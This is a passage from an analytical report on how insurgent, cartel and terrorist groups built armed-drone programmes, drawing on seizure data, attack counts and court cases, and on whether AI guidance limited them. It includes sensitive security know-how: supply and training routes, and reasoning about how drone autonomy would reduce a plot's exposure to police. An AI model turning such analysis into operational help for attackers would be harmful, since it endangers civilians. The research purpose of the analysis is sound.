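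Dass believes that an engineer led the brigade, reported directly to the head of HTS and had a substantial budget. Recruits trained on flight simulators and then in the field, some of them through a military academy that HTS had set up to standardise its forces. A rebel commander claimed that the group's Shaheen drones were made locally and developed without foreign assistance, using the expertise of former regime personnel (MEMRI's *Syrian Anti-Regime Forces Make Extensive Use Of Locally-Developed And Produced Shahin Drones* (2024)).

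The Washington Post reported that Ukraine's military intelligence agency did help HTS with other drones, sending about 150 FPV drones and 20 experienced operators. McDonald argues that this aid played a modest role, because HTS had by then been building drones for five years and much of the necessary knowledge was available online.

That is probably right about the programme as a whole, but the 150 drones from Ukraine were a useful addition. The offensive lasted less than two weeks, so even 20 strikes a day would have meant no more than about 260 in total. If each strike took two or three FPV drones, as is common in Ukraine, the shipment could have been enough for 50 to 75 strikes. The operators may have been more useful than the drones if they had time to teach. McDonald notes that details are scarce, so it is hard to be more precise.

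HTS pilots steered their drones by live video. Rebel leaders told journalists that the Shaheen drones had an error margin of less than five percent, far better than anything Ukrainian pilots report. Either the Syrian army did very little jamming or the claim is mostly propaganda. HTS took the capital without autonomous drones. McDonald thinks its professional organisation and the regime's weakness mattered more than drones of any kind.

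### The Houthis

The Houthis are the only one of the four groups with a committed state sponsor. The Century Foundation, an American think tank, studied their weapons supply using about 150 interviews and a database of more than 140 seizures. Hezbollah advisers began working with the Houthis around 2006. When the Houthis captured Yemen's capital in 2014, their most advanced weapons were still rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles.

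The Houthis began using drones in 2016, at first crashing unarmed ones into the air-defence equipment of the Saudi-led coalition. By mid-2019 they were repeatedly attacking sites in Saudi Arabia. Conflict Armament Research's *Evolution of UAVs employed by Houthi forces in Yemen* covers part of the period in between. Its investigators, who trace weapons recovered in war zones, examined seven captured drones from the early period. The drones were identical, some had consecutive serial numbers, and the investigators concluded that Iran had manufactured them. An eighth, which coalition forces captured in April 2018, had mostly the same parts inside a crude body that the Houthis had probably made themselves. The body is the largest part of a drone and so the hardest to smuggle.

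Local production has since expanded. Components and raw materials made up about 35 percent of recorded seizures in 2020 and more than 80 percent of the items seized in 2024 and 2025. These figures cover weapons of all kinds, and seizures are not a random sample of what gets through, since inspectors who learn to look for parts will find more of them. But satellite images show growing night-time light at six probable production or storage sites, which is consistent with an expansion in local production.

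Conflict Armament Research's *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* documents more than 800 missile and drone components seized in 2024 and 2025. Investigators could link only 5 percent of these to Iranian production, as The Jerusalem Post reports, and the rest carried the brands of companies from many countries. An expert commissioned by The Century Foundation nevertheless found that every major Houthi missile and aerial drone has an Iranian counterpart.

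So Iran's most important contribution may be the knowledge of which parts to use and how to make them work together, more than the parts themselves. According to a confidential UN report summarised by Cyprus Mail (2024), Houthi fighters travelled to Iran, Lebanon and Iraq for technical training. The UN investigators credited Iranian, Hezbollah and Iraqi specialists with turning the Houthis from a local group into a powerful military organisation. This supports Kempkey and colleagues' argument that tacit knowledge is scarcer than equipment.

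Houthi engineers still depend on Iran for their most complex weapons. A boat that a Yemeni force intercepted in June 2025 carried about 750 tonnes of weapons and materials, and The National (2026) reports that recent seizures included types the Houthis were not previously known to have. The boat's cargo included more than 50 seekers, the devices that help missiles find their targets. These seekers are the closest thing to autonomous guidance in any of the four histories, and they arrived as finished missile parts. The group's long-range attack drones are better classed as autopilot-guided than autonomous, because they generally follow a planned route to a fixed location.

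Some of the Houthis' reputation rests on attacks they did not carry out. They claimed responsibility for the 2019 strike on Saudi oil facilities, but UN investigators found that it had not come from Yemen, according to The Washington Institute. Excluding that strike, the Houthis carried out more than 350 drone attacks on local and regional enemies before October 2023.

### The resistance in Myanmar

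Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021 and killed hundreds of protesters in the following months. Many young people fled the cities and joined new armed groups, some of which allied with ethnic armies that had fought the state for decades. The first report of a resistance drone attack dates from December 2021. ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) counts more than 2,100 drone strike events by resistance groups between then and mid-2025.

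That figure understates the activity because ACLED, which collects data on conflicts, counts several strikes on one place in one day as a single event and records strikes during active fighting as battles. *How Myanmar’s War Became the World’s Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026) estimates that resistance forces probably dropped more than 20,000 bombs in a single campaign, Operation 1027, which began in late 2023. *2 years after coup, drones turning the tide for Myanmar’s armed resistance* (Radio Free Asia) reports that one drone unit claimed 437 attacks in 2022, though the unit raises money from its supporters and so has an incentive to overstate its count.

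Several things made the quick start possible. Chinese agricultural drones were already common in Myanmar, so some people knew how to fly them before the war. Other drones were easy to order online and bring across the Thai or Chinese border. Many of the new fighters were young, urban and comfortable with technology, and they learned from online videos and manuals. They also had hardly any guns or ammunition, so they badly needed an alternative. A group called Shar Htoo Waw trained drone units and supplied materials.

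No central authority organised production. *Adaptation and Innovation* (2024), an interview-based master's thesis, proposes that the move from bought to home-built drones depended on networks of technical experts, financial backers and people who could handle logistics. It also finds that drone use differed between regions. The Centre on Armed Groups says decentralisation encouraged new tactics but also fragmented command, which made large operations harder to coordinate.

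Complex attacks took extensive preparation. In November 2024, resistance groups sent 24 drones against an airbase and an army base in Meiktila, damaging two aircraft and two weapons factories. They had planned the operation for nearly a year and lost a dozen drones across the trials and the attack.

By then their advantage was shrinking. The army had begun to deploy jammers widely, and in November 2024 China started to restrict exports of drones and parts across its border. An agricultural drone that cost $3,000 in 2023 cost about $6,250 by 2025. In the east, a Karenni force that had retaken most of its state had to choose its battles carefully to avoid wasting drones, according to Geopolitical Monitor. By July 2025, analysts described the resistance's drone operations as severely eroded (DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare*).

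The army meanwhile copied its opponents' use of drones. It bought an initial 2,000 to 3,000 agricultural drones from China in mid-2024, within a year of its defeats in Operation 1027, and received Chinese and Russian training. NDTV reports that by 2026 the resistance groups were also using jammers and improvised defences against the army's drones.

### Territory, sponsors and skilled people

| | Islamic State | HTS | Houthis | Myanmar resistance |
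|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to regular use | Over 2 years from first filming | About 5 years from first production | About 3 years from first recorded use | 10 months from the coup to the first reported attack, regular use soon after |
| Supply | Commercial drones from many countries | Commercial parts, some Ukrainian drones | Iranian drones, then imported parts | Chinese commercial drones |
| Skills | Foreign recruits | Local engineers, former regime personnel | Iranian, Hezbollah and Iraqi trainers | Young volunteers, online material |
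| Production | Centralised | Small scattered workshops | Local assembly, growing in scale | Many independent units |
| Main limits | Loss of territory, countermeasures | Shortages, sanctions | Dependence on Iran for complex parts | Jamming, supply, cost |
| Autonomy | None reported | None reported | Planned routes | None reported |

The times are only roughly comparable, because each starts from a different event. They still vary a lot, and the group with the most powerful sponsor was not the fastest.

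All four programmes succeeded, which limits what a comparison can show. A feature the groups share may be essential, or it may just be common among large insurgencies. A state sponsor cannot be essential, because the Islamic State and the Myanmar resistance succeeded without one. A sponsor seems to matter more for the kind of drone a group can use. The Houthis have attacked targets up to 2,600 kilometres away, much farther than any of the other three groups has.

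The role of territory is harder to assess. Each group had somewhere to practise, store equipment and crash drones without attracting the police. But many of Myanmar's new groups began with little secure land and used drones to gain more, so success with drones can also lead to holding territory. Territory is also not enough on its own, since the Taliban disbanded their drone unit after winning control of Afghanistan.

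In Myanmar, the three ethnic armies behind Operation 1027 had land, money and decades of military experience, but they still drew on the newer groups' experience with drones when they began using them on a large scale in late 2023. This suggests that resources did not fully substitute for practice. However, all three had largely observed ceasefires until then, so they had less reason to buy drones.

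Skilled people were important everywhere, but individuals were often replaceable. Hamas suffered from losing key people, whereas the Islamic State's programme peaked after Sujan's death. The Islamic State may have coped better because it had already spread its knowledge through forms, training and a large workforce. These programmes most plausibly began with a few people who could teach and a safe place to practise. Money and a steady supply of drones then determined how large they became.

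Successful programmes get much more attention than abandoned ones, which is a serious problem for all such explanations. A group that gives up after a few crashes leaves no videos, no wreckage for investigators to trace and probably no captured files. ACLED's interviews recorded one rare example, a small group in Myanmar's Sagaing region that went back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones to jammers. There may be many more like it. The times in the table therefore describe unusually capable groups, and a typical group would probably take longer or never succeed.

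### Whether AI was ever the constraint

None of these accounts names a lack of AI as an obstacle, but this supports the friction claim less strongly than it first appears to. The accounts mostly examine where the drones came from, and the Islamic State's programme collapsed years before anyone sold a guidance module for $70, so analysts would not have listed the lack of one as an obstacle.

The Islamic State disrupted an army's advance, HTS helped to bring down a government, and the Myanmar resistance captured dozens of towns, all using piloted drones. Jamming was limited or patchy for much of this time. Arnold reports, for example, that Myanmar's army had too few jammers to make much difference before 2024. Under those conditions, piloted drones were good enough, and better AI would have added little.

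The resistance in Myanmar since 2024 is the best candidate for an armed group held back by a lack of AI. Jamming became a major cause of drone failure there, as it had in Ukraine, where guidance software reduced the problem. At Ukrainian prices, a guidance module would add about 1 percent to the cost of an agricultural drone. But the software might not have suited the resistance's fleet, because many of its drones drop bombs and return instead of diving into their targets.

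The resistance also failed to adopt fibre-optic FPV drones, the remedy that needs no AI. These drones were changing the war in Ukraine by late 2024, but Arnold found no similar shift in Myanmar even during 2025. He attributes this partly to complacency after the victories of 2023 and 2024. Rising prices, China's restrictions and fragmented command probably contributed too. The resistance would have faced many of the same difficulties in obtaining, integrating and distributing AI guidance. Its opponents had fewer difficulties, because China and Russia were willing to sell them equipment and teach them to use it.

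## What attack counts show in the Sahel and Latin America

Investigators have not obtained internal documents or seized large cargoes from most armed groups that use drones. For insurgents in the Sahel and for cartels and rebels in Mexico and Colombia, the main public evidence is the number of attacks. These counts have risen steeply, which shows that groups can expand piloted drone attacks very quickly, but they are much weaker evidence of why the attacks increased.

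### What counts as one attack

Most of the figures for the Sahel come from ACLED, whose event counts also understated the resistance's drone use in Myanmar. ACLED (2026) merges a day's strikes in one place into a single event if the attackers and their opponents are the same. It files drone strikes during a gunfight under battles and mentions the drones only in a notes column. If defenders stop a drone before it does harm, the event goes into a third category. A full count requires searching all three categories, so two people using the same data can easily get different totals.

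These rules hide the size of attacks. In September 2023, fighters from JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, dropped two bombs on a rival militia, and neither exploded. In March 2026, the separatists of the Azawad Liberation Front sent about 25 drones against a military camp at Gao airport in northern Mali. Each attack would normally count as one event. Attack counts for Colombia have the same problem. METIS's *UAV event in Colombia on Thu 13th August 2026* (2026) describes 43 explosives dropped on one base, and First Post's *Three soldiers killed in explosive guerilla drone attack on military garrison* reports an assault with at least 20 drones.

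Some failures, such as JNIM's two duds, appear in the data because somebody saw and reported them, but a drone that never leaves the ground or crashes in the bush usually goes unrecorded. Colombia One's *Colombian Army Struggles Against Guerrilla's US$600 Combat Drones* describes an oil station where soldiers brought down 50 armed drones in 15 days. The next day, a larger drone got through and killed a soldier. A count of harmful attacks would include only one of the at least 51 launches in those 16 days.

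The total in a dataset therefore depends on several quantities:

recorded events = launches × share with a visible result × share that somebody reports ÷ launches per event

A doubling in the attack count could result from twice as many launches, more reliable drones, or new attention from journalists. Outsiders cannot calculate a hit rate from the count because they do not know how many drones the groups launched.

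### The Sahel and Nigeria

The 187 JNIM attacks that Corey-Boulet and colleagues report come from unpublished ACLED data that run to mid-November 2026. The separatist Azawad Liberation Front and its predecessors carried out another 48, for a total of 235 across four West African countries. Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which fights mainly in north-eastern Nigeria, had carried out 15 attacks since 2024.

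Earlier ACLED figures give a rough idea of the pace. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) reports more than 100 cases for JNIM by March 2026. Dutch Caribbean News' *Are ‘low-cost, high-impact’ drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?* reports 28 attacks by the separatists in 2024 and 2025. In February 2026, ACLED attributed ten drone attacks to ISWAP.

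| Group | Earlier count | By mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| JNIM | More than 100 by March 2026 | 187 |
| Azawad Liberation Front and predecessors | 28 by the end of 2025 | 48 |
| ISWAP | 10 by early February 2026 | 15 |

If the two JNIM figures count the same things, the group carried out up to 86 attacks in eight months, after more than 100 in the previous two and a half years. That would be at most about three times the earlier monthly rate, and less if the earlier total was, say, 130.

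ACLED's February statement lists 16 ISWAP drone incidents, but six were surveillance flights and ten were attacks. The 15 attacks in November are therefore an increase of five.

Fifteen attacks is also surprisingly few for a group that makes its own drones. ABC News' *A militant group in Nigeria ramps up homemade drones for attacks* (2026) relays a report by the Institute for Security Studies, an African think tank, which found that ISWAP has moved from looting drones to making them "on a commercial scale" in its own workshops. The institute relied on insurgent informants and intelligence sources, and either might have exaggerated. The production may also be recent, or most of the drones may be for scouting. ISWAP also often uses drones alongside ground assaults, which a search that left out battles would miss.

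The institute stresses that ISWAP did this without a foreign state's backing. However, UN experts reported in 2025 that the Islamic State had sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to teach drone skills to its affiliates in the region.

In *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, Lyammouri and Milnes (2026) list 245 drone incidents in seven countries between September 2023 and 3 July 2026. They compiled this separate list for the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank. More than four months later, ACLED's figures for JNIM, the separatists and ISWAP added up to only 250, so either the Moroccan list uses a looser definition or ACLED misses a fair number of attacks.

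An earlier study from the same think tank, cited in *Drone Terror Rising* (Solano, 2026), found just over 30 attacks in the Sahel by June 2025, 82 percent of them in the last four months of the period. A rise from about 30 to 245 in a year would be extraordinary. Some of the increase probably comes from searching a wider area more thoroughly.

### The course in 2023

Mohamed Elmaouloud Ramadane, the separatists' spokesman, told Reuters that their 30-day course with Ukrainian instructors took place outside Mali. About ten months later, in July 2024, the group's drone team, Unit 6, first used one-way attack drones, against Malian and Russian forces at Tinzaouaten on the Algerian border. The group denies that Ukrainians took a direct part in its operations.

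Reuters could not establish who in Ukraine had helped. On 2 November 2026, the Ukrainian foreign ministry denied that Kyiv "supports illegal armed groups", which is hard to reconcile with Ramadane's account unless the instructors were acting privately. Ukraine has at least as much reason to deny the connection as the separatists have to publicize a powerful ally.

JNIM's first recorded drone attack was in September 2023, ten months before July 2024, so it started bombing at about the time the separatists were taking their course. There is no public evidence that JNIM had foreign instructors, and Reuters could not determine whether it later learned anything from its separatist allies. The group evidently did not need formal training to begin dropping bombs, although the first two did not explode.

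Training may have mattered more for how quickly groups improved once they had started. Lyammouri and Milnes find that the separatists started later than JNIM but advanced faster, with fewer and more precise strikes. JNIM carried out the most strikes but had demonstrated no new capability in over a year. This is the pattern to expect if good instructors pass on tacit knowledge that a group otherwise acquires slowly.

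However, this comparison covers only two groups, and they may have different goals. JNIM may have settled on simple bombing because it is cheaper, since a drone that drops a bomb can return and fly again. Analysts also told Reuters that JNIM increased its one-way attacks in 2026, so it may be less stagnant than Lyammouri and Milnes suggest.

### Too few drones

Lyammouri and Milnes think a shortage of drones, more than a lack of capability, probably keeps the Sahel's groups from doing more damage. The groups have tried nearly every advanced method but use none of them often. During the joint offensive of April 2026, the separatists released footage of only four drone strikes in the city of Kidal, though they may not have published every strike they filmed. Lyammouri and Milnes attribute the low number to limited supplies, too few operators and unreliable equipment.

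Lyammouri and Milnes also estimate that JNIM needed about three months to prepare its first attack and about fourteen months to prepare its coordinated cross-border assault of June 2025. The attack at Gao airport involved 18 pilots. They estimate that training these pilots took 8,600 hours and used up about 180 drones, or nearly 480 hours and ten drones per pilot.

Nobody observed this training. Lyammouri and Milnes based their estimates on Ukrainian data, adjusted for heat, dust, supply and other local conditions. Their estimate for a group would be the same even if the group had found a way to train with fewer drones. The conclusion that drones are the scarce resource also follows partly from the assumption that training uses so many of them.

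If they are right, the bottleneck is supply, which is a form of operational friction. AI could still help these groups, because software that doubled the hit rate would let them hit twice as many targets with the same number of drones.

But the software's largest benefit in Ukraine was protection against jamming, and defenders in the Sahel used counter-drone systems in only ten of the 245 incidents, so most of the gain there would have to come from correcting pilots' mistakes. The true share of attacks that met some defence is probably higher, because a drone that a jammer brings down in the desert is unlikely to be recorded.

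Meanwhile, pilots have been making fewer mistakes without such help. Lyammouri and Milnes classed about 71 percent of operators as basic in 2024 and 43 percent in 2025.

### Mexico

Mexican cartels expanded their drone attacks earlier than the Sahel's insurgents did. The CSIS count that Kempkey and colleagues cite has 5 cartel drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Armament Research Services' *Mexican Drug Cartel Use of UAV-delivered Munitions* dates the practice to 2017 at the latest.

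Armament Research Services also gives the figure of 260, but for the whole of 2023. If the cartels carried out 260 attacks in six months, they were on course to more than double the previous year's total, but if it took them twelve months, growth had slowed to about 12 percent. Anyone forecasting from this series needs to find out which period is correct.

No later national figure is comparable. *Mexico Logs 16 Armed-Drone Strikes on Army Across Five States*, a summary of defence ministry documents by the aggregator Particle.news, gives 16 attacks on army personnel in 2025. That count leaves out attacks on police, civilians and rival cartels, so it does not show that attacks fell from 260 to 16. NCITE (2026), a research centre at the University of Nebraska Omaha, analysed public information on armed drone incidents from 2021 to 2025, but included only those attributed to cartels that the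 United States designated as terrorist organisations in 2025.

The indirect evidence suggests that attacks have kept increasing. *Mexican drug cartels are increasingly using bomb-laden drones and improvised explosive devices* (Verza, 2026) quotes Vanda Felbab-Brown, an organised crime expert at the Brookings Institution, who sees a "steady intensification of violence". Mexico's army reported in 2023 that it had seized about 2,800 explosive devices nationwide in four and a half years. In 2024, authorities deactivated nearly 3,200 in Michoacán state alone. These totals include buried bombs as well as those meant for drones, and the government has not published newer national figures.

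In July 2025, reports emerged that men linked to Latin American cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion, its force of foreign volunteers, to learn to fly FPV drones. Kempkey and colleagues point out that the growth in attacks came before these reports. The first jump, from 5 attacks to 107, also came before Ukraine created the legion in 2022. Experience in Ukraine may have improved the cartels' methods since then, but it cannot explain how the drone attacks began.

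### Colombia

Colombia has better and more recent figures, from several organisations that count differently. The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) compares ACLED's figures with the defence ministry's. Latin America Reports' *Colombia’s top military commander says army facing increasingly sophisticated drones* explains what the ministry's 2025 figure covers. The UN's *Ataques con Sistemas Aéreos No Tripulados (UAS) con Artefactos Explosivos en Colombia* (2026), ABC News' *Colombia races to counter a surge in drone bomb attacks* (2026) and Zócalo's *Aumentan ataques con drones bomba en Colombia, se registra uno diario* (2026) give counts for 2026. The ABC News article cites the Ideas for Peace Foundation, a Colombian think tank.

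| Who counted | Period | Attacks | What is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED | 2023, 2024, 2025 | 1, 38, 149 | Events under ACLED's rules |
| Defence ministry | 2023, 2024, 2025 | 0, 61, 333 | In 2025, attacks that struck a target or caused damage |
| UN | January to May 2026 | 121 | Attacks with explosives, from open sources |
| Ideas for Peace Foundation | January to September 2026 | 323 | Probably attacks on the security forces |
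| Figure in Zócalo | January to early November 2026 | 358 | Attacks by drones carrying explosives |

The ministry counted more than twice as many attacks as ACLED in 2025, even though it left out those that did no damage. It presumably receives reports from units in remote places that no journalist visits, and it may separately count strikes that ACLED would merge. Between 2024 and 2025, ACLED's total roughly quadrupled, while the ministry's rose more than fivefold.

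The foundation's figure of 323 may also be too narrow to serve as a national total. ABC News presents it as all drone attacks nationwide, but *318 ataques con drones contra la Fuerza Pública en 2026* (Rodríguez Sánchez, 2026) reports that the foundation counted 318 attacks on soldiers and police alone over almost the same period. In the UN's data, the army and police were the target in only about 60 percent of attacks. If that share is typical, the national total for those nine months would be over 500.

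Drone attacks in Colombia kept increasing in 2026. The UN's monthly count rose from 13 in January to 32 in May. The total for those five months was 121, up from 49 a year earlier, according to Confirmado's *Los ataques con drones han aumentado un 146 % en Colombia* (2026). The attacks killed 21 people and wounded 145, or about one death for every six attacks. Most drone attacks in Colombia are evidently much less deadly than the rare catastrophic ones elsewhere.

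### Growth with human pilots

Colombian armed groups went from almost no drone attacks to hundreds a year in about two years, and JNIM became a regular user in only slightly more time. There is no publicly confirmed attack in either region in which software chose the target. This growth therefore did not require AI, and neither did the earlier drone programmes in the Middle East.

Reports often call the attack at Gao a "swarm", which can suggest autonomy because engineers usually keep the word for drones that coordinate with each other. Lyammouri and Milnes use it to mean only a large coordinated launch. The attack involved 18 pilots for 25 drones, more people than one would expect if the drones flew themselves. The UN also reports swarm attacks in Colombia, which it defines as connected drones under a single command centre, but that definition doesn't specify how much the software decides.

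Terminal guidance is harder to rule out. Reuters describes a drone in a Malian video that "locks on to" a vehicle, and Lyammouri and Milnes describe separatist operators "adjusting the lock" between strikes. These phrases could refer to tracking software or to a pilot's aim. ACLED does not even record the type of drone systematically, so software may have helped guide some of the drones in its data during the last seconds of an attack without anyone noticing.

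The growth shows only that the lack of autonomous drones did not prevent hundreds of attacks. It also does not show that AI would add little in the future, because a group that has expanded for years with human pilots can still run short of them or face an army that has bought jammers.

### Easier attacks, or more reason to attack

A rise in attacks could mean that operational friction has fallen, so groups can carry out attacks they already wanted to make, or that they want to attack more. Colombians disagree about the cause. President Abelardo de la Espriella calls the increase retaliation for his security crackdown. Camilo Mendoza, a security consultant and retired air force major, thinks armed groups now find it easier and cheaper to make drones than to import them, and cites a workshop with 3D printers that police found in the city of Pasto in late November 2026.

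The timing counts against the president's explanation. He took office on 7 August 2026, and by Zócalo's figures, attacks between that day and 11 November were 140 percent higher than a year before. But the UN's figures show that attacks were already up 146 percent between January and May, under his predecessor, so the crackdown cannot have started the growth, though it may have helped to sustain it. Timing also weakens Mendoza's explanation, since one workshop discovered in late 2026 is not much evidence about what happened in 2024.

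A better test is whether drone attacks grew faster than other attacks. EFE's *Más territorio y más drones* (2026) reports that all attacks on Colombia's security forces rose by 62 percent, while drone attacks rose by 132 percent. If both figures cover the same period and the same targets, drones' share of all attacks rose by about 43 percent (2.32 ÷ 1.62 ≈ 1.43). Some of the growth in drone attacks therefore came from a more violent conflict, which would have raised their number even if drones had become no easier to use, and the rest came from groups choosing drones more often.

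The Sahel's war has intensified too. ACLED figures in AP's *What to know about the conflict in Mali* (2026) show 35 percent more deaths from militant attacks in the first seven months of 2026 than in the same months of 2024. Drone attacks grew much faster over the same period. Deaths are a poor measure of how often groups attack, but general escalation probably does not account for most of the increase in drone attacks.

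ACLED found drone use in 12 Colombian municipalities in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Attacks per affected municipality rose only from 3.2 to 3.6, so nearly all the growth in attacks came from their spreading to new places. In the Sahel, Lyammouri and Milnes find that the delay before one group adopts another's new capability has fallen to as little as two months. Both patterns are consistent with drone use becoming easier to copy.

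The attack counts are also consistent with a change in motive. A commander who sees a rival's drone destroy an army post learns that drones work, and may want some for that reason alone. Colombian groups have also expanded their territory, and are now present in 627 municipalities, according to EFE. They would have brought drones to new places even if drones had become no easier to get.

Even a growing preference for drones over other weapons therefore does not prove that friction fell. To tell whether it did, researchers would need information that attack counts leave out, such as what each group paid for its equipment and how long its members took to learn to use it.

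## Court cases against individuals and small cells

Drone attacks outside war zones are too rare to learn much from counting them, so the best evidence comes from criminal cases. Five cases from the United States, Britain and Belgium give some idea of how far individuals and small cells get and what stops them. The list is not complete, and the details of two cases come from accusations, not verdicts.

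### Three men with drones

Jason Muzzicato, of Bangor, Pennsylvania, is the only one of the defendants whom prosecutors described as having used a drone as a weapon. According to the Justice Department's *Northampton County Man Indicted for Illegally Possessing Guns, Homemade Bombs*, he had a camera quadcopter, seven homemade bombs and ten guns while under a court order not to harass or threaten an intimate partner. When a judge sentenced him to five years in prison in 2020, the department said he had dropped explosives from the drone to terrorise a former girlfriend, according to Counter-IED Report's *Pennsylvania*. He admitted possessing a bomb, possessing guns despite the court order and flying an unregistered aircraft, but none of these offences requires proof of an attack.

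If the department's account is right, operational friction did little to stop Muzzicato. He used an ordinary consumer drone against a private individual and apparently had no organisation behind him. Prosecutors also accused him of using methamphetamine, which suggests that a crude drone attack does not require a careful, highly capable person. But none of the charges concerned an injury, so his case is weak evidence that people like him can do serious harm.

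Mohamad Al-Bared, a PhD student at the University of Birmingham who had studied mechanical and chemical engineering, had far more technical skill. The Boar's *Coventry-based student who built ‘kamikaze’ drone for IS jailed for life* (2024) reports that he began work in July 2022 and that the prototype he built in his bedroom had, according to prosecutors, a range of up to five kilometres. Police raided his home in Coventry on 31 January 2023. He claimed that he had researched the Islamic State to argue against its aims at a mosque, according to The National (2023). The jury convicted him, and he received a life sentence with a minimum of 20 years.

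Al-Bared was closer to a supplier than a lone attacker. He meant the drone for the Islamic State to use in a war zone, according to Counter Terrorism Policing, the British police network that investigated him. He had researched how to get it there and set up a fake company so he could pretend to be travelling on business. The Islamic State had already carried out hundreds of attacks with ordinary commercial drones, so one prototype from Coventry would probably have added little.

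Skyler Philippi, of Columbia, Tennessee, came closest to launching a planned attack on infrastructure. According to the Justice Department's *Columbia Man Pleads Guilty to Attempting to Use a Weapon*, he told an informant in June 2024 that he wanted to carry out a mass shooting. A month later he told another informant about attacking electrical substations. He had studied earlier substation attacks and decided that guns would not be enough. He built his own drone because he thought doing so would attract less police attention, and Nashville Scene reports that he test-flew it.

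Philippi tried to get explosives from undercover FBI employees. They drove with him to the site on 2 November 2024 and took up positions as lookouts. When agents arrested him, the drone was switched on and the bomb was beside it. The Justice Department describes the bomb as armed, but according to Nashville Scene the pipe bombs came from informants and were inert. If so, the attack could not have worked. Philippi pleaded guilty in September 2025, and the court set his sentencing for January 2026.

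A sting operation like this one is good evidence of what a person is willing to do, but not of what he could have done alone. Philippi could build and fly a drone, but it is unclear whether he could have armed it, because the FBI appeared to solve that problem for him. He had bought some bomb material himself, so without the agents he might have given up, found another supplier or tried something cruder.

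### Two plots that police broke up earlier

In June 2026 the FBI arrested several men over an alleged plot to attack a cage-fighting show at the White House. The Justice Department's *Five Men Arrested and Charged in Plot to Attack* alleges that they planned to set off explosive drones on one side of the arena and shoot officials as the crowd fled. One man allegedly proposed five teams of three, each with a sniper, a lookout and a drone operator. On 7 June, a week before the show, another was allegedly still urging members to contribute to a $1,300 fund for drones and explosives, or $260 per team. The alleged planner said he had one drone and was working on more.

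DroneXL (2026) concluded from the first complaints that the drones were the least developed part of the plan, because the documents describe no finished explosive drone, while agents seized rifles, pistols and a large amount of ammunition. Charges that prosecutors announced six days later suggest the group was somewhat more capable. According to the Justice Department's *FBI Arrests Two More Men in Washington and Missouri*, one member had experience building and flying drones, and another had received a 3D printer to make them. The group may therefore have had the necessary skill but too little time. *8 men indicted in planned drone and sniper attack on White House* (Smyth and Tucker, 2026) reported that the court records do not show clearly how close the men came to being able to act.

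Vugrincic (2026), in *Ohio mom tipped off law enforcement to alleged UFC fight attack plot*, reports that police learned of the plot when the mother of a 19-year-old defendant called them on 10 June, four days before the UFC event, because she was worried about his gun purchases and online activity. A grand jury later indicted eight men from six states (Justice Department, *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men in Conspiracies Related to Plot*, 2026). Two of them pleaded not guilty, and the trial is set for 14 September (1490 WMRN, *White House UFC Attack Plot Suspects Enter Plea*, 2026).

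The Belgian case involved even fewer people. In October 2025, police in Antwerp detained three young men over a suspected plot to attack politicians with a drone carrying explosives. The Associated Press' *Belgian police detain 3 over a suspected plot to attack politicians* (2025) names Prime Minister Bart De Wever as one of the suspected targets. Officers found an improvised device in one home, which did not work at the time, and a 3D printer in another. Prosecutors believe the printer was for making parts. Belga News Agency's *Three young men arrested in Antwerp over alleged terror plot targeting politicians* reports that police soon released one of the three. Prosecutors told DW and other media that the plot appeared to be jihadist-inspired. The trial of two young men was due to open on 8 December 2026, according to Aktualności.BE's *Proces młodych dżihadystów w Antwerpii* (2026).

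### Whether friction or the police stopped them

Police interrupted four of the five before any attack, so it is hard to know who would have failed anyway. Statisticians call this censoring, meaning that observation stops before the outcome. A weapon unfinished at the time of arrest shows only that its builder needed more time. Al-Bared had worked for about six months, and Philippi was arrested about four months after he first described attacking substations. The armed groups that built successful drone programmes often took longer than that to use them regularly, so slow progress is not proof of incompetence. The device in Antwerp may have failed because its makers lacked skill, or they may not have finished it.

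The White House plot is better evidence for friction because it had a fixed date. Attackers who can wait lose little from a delay, but this group's target would be in place for only one evening. With a week left, the group allegedly had one drone and a plan for five drone operators. Even without the arrests, it would probably have had to attack with fewer drones than planned or with guns alone, though the guns could have killed many people. After the first arrest, one alleged sniper lost contact with the man who was to drive him to Washington and arranged to travel with someone else, according to the Justice Department.

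Friction can also expose people to the police. Philippi had to ask others for explosives, and the people he asked worked for the FBI. His failure through friction therefore cannot be clearly separated from his getting caught. He also accepted the extra work of building a drone to reduce the risk of discovery, which suggests that secrecy made his preparations harder.

In the two cases with the clearest histories, the suspects first drew attention for reasons other than drones. Philippi's first reported conversation with an informant was about a shooting, and the mother in Ohio was worried about guns and online activity. A drone that was easier to build or fly would not have hidden either concern. Police and prosecutors have said much less about what first led them to Muzzicato, Al-Bared and the Antwerp suspects.

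Recruiting more people brings in skills but makes a leak more likely. If each accomplice independently had a 5 percent chance of exposing a plot, a person with one accomplice would stay hidden 95 percent of the time, but a group of fifteen would stay hidden only 49 percent of the time (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49). Replacing five drone operators with drones that flew themselves would raise that to 63 percent (0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63). The 5 percent is invented, but the example shows a benefit of autonomy unrelated to accuracy or jamming. AI advice might similarly replace some of the people a plotter now asks for help. Neither would have removed the need for the defendant whose mother called the police, since prosecutors do not describe him as a drone operator.

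### What a lone attacker lacks

A small cell has no territory of its own, so it has to practise where neighbours or passers-by may notice. Philippi managed a test flight, unsurprisingly, since flying drones is a common hobby. Testing explosives discreetly is much harder, so a cell may not know whether its weapon works until the attack.

Spare drones matter too, because even trained crews in Ukraine usually fail. If each drone has a 20 percent chance of success, a group that can make five independent attempts has a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). A lone attacker with a second drone may not get to use it, because a failed first attempt will alert the police.

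Experienced colleagues are harder to replace than equipment. Al-Bared was an engineer and contacted the Islamic State online, but he had nobody working alongside him who had used a drone in combat. The White House group allegedly had a member who could build and fly drones. However, he lived in Washington state and the alleged planner lived in Nebraska, so much of any teaching would have had to happen online. Spreading across the country may have helped the group find recruits, but it probably made practising together harder.

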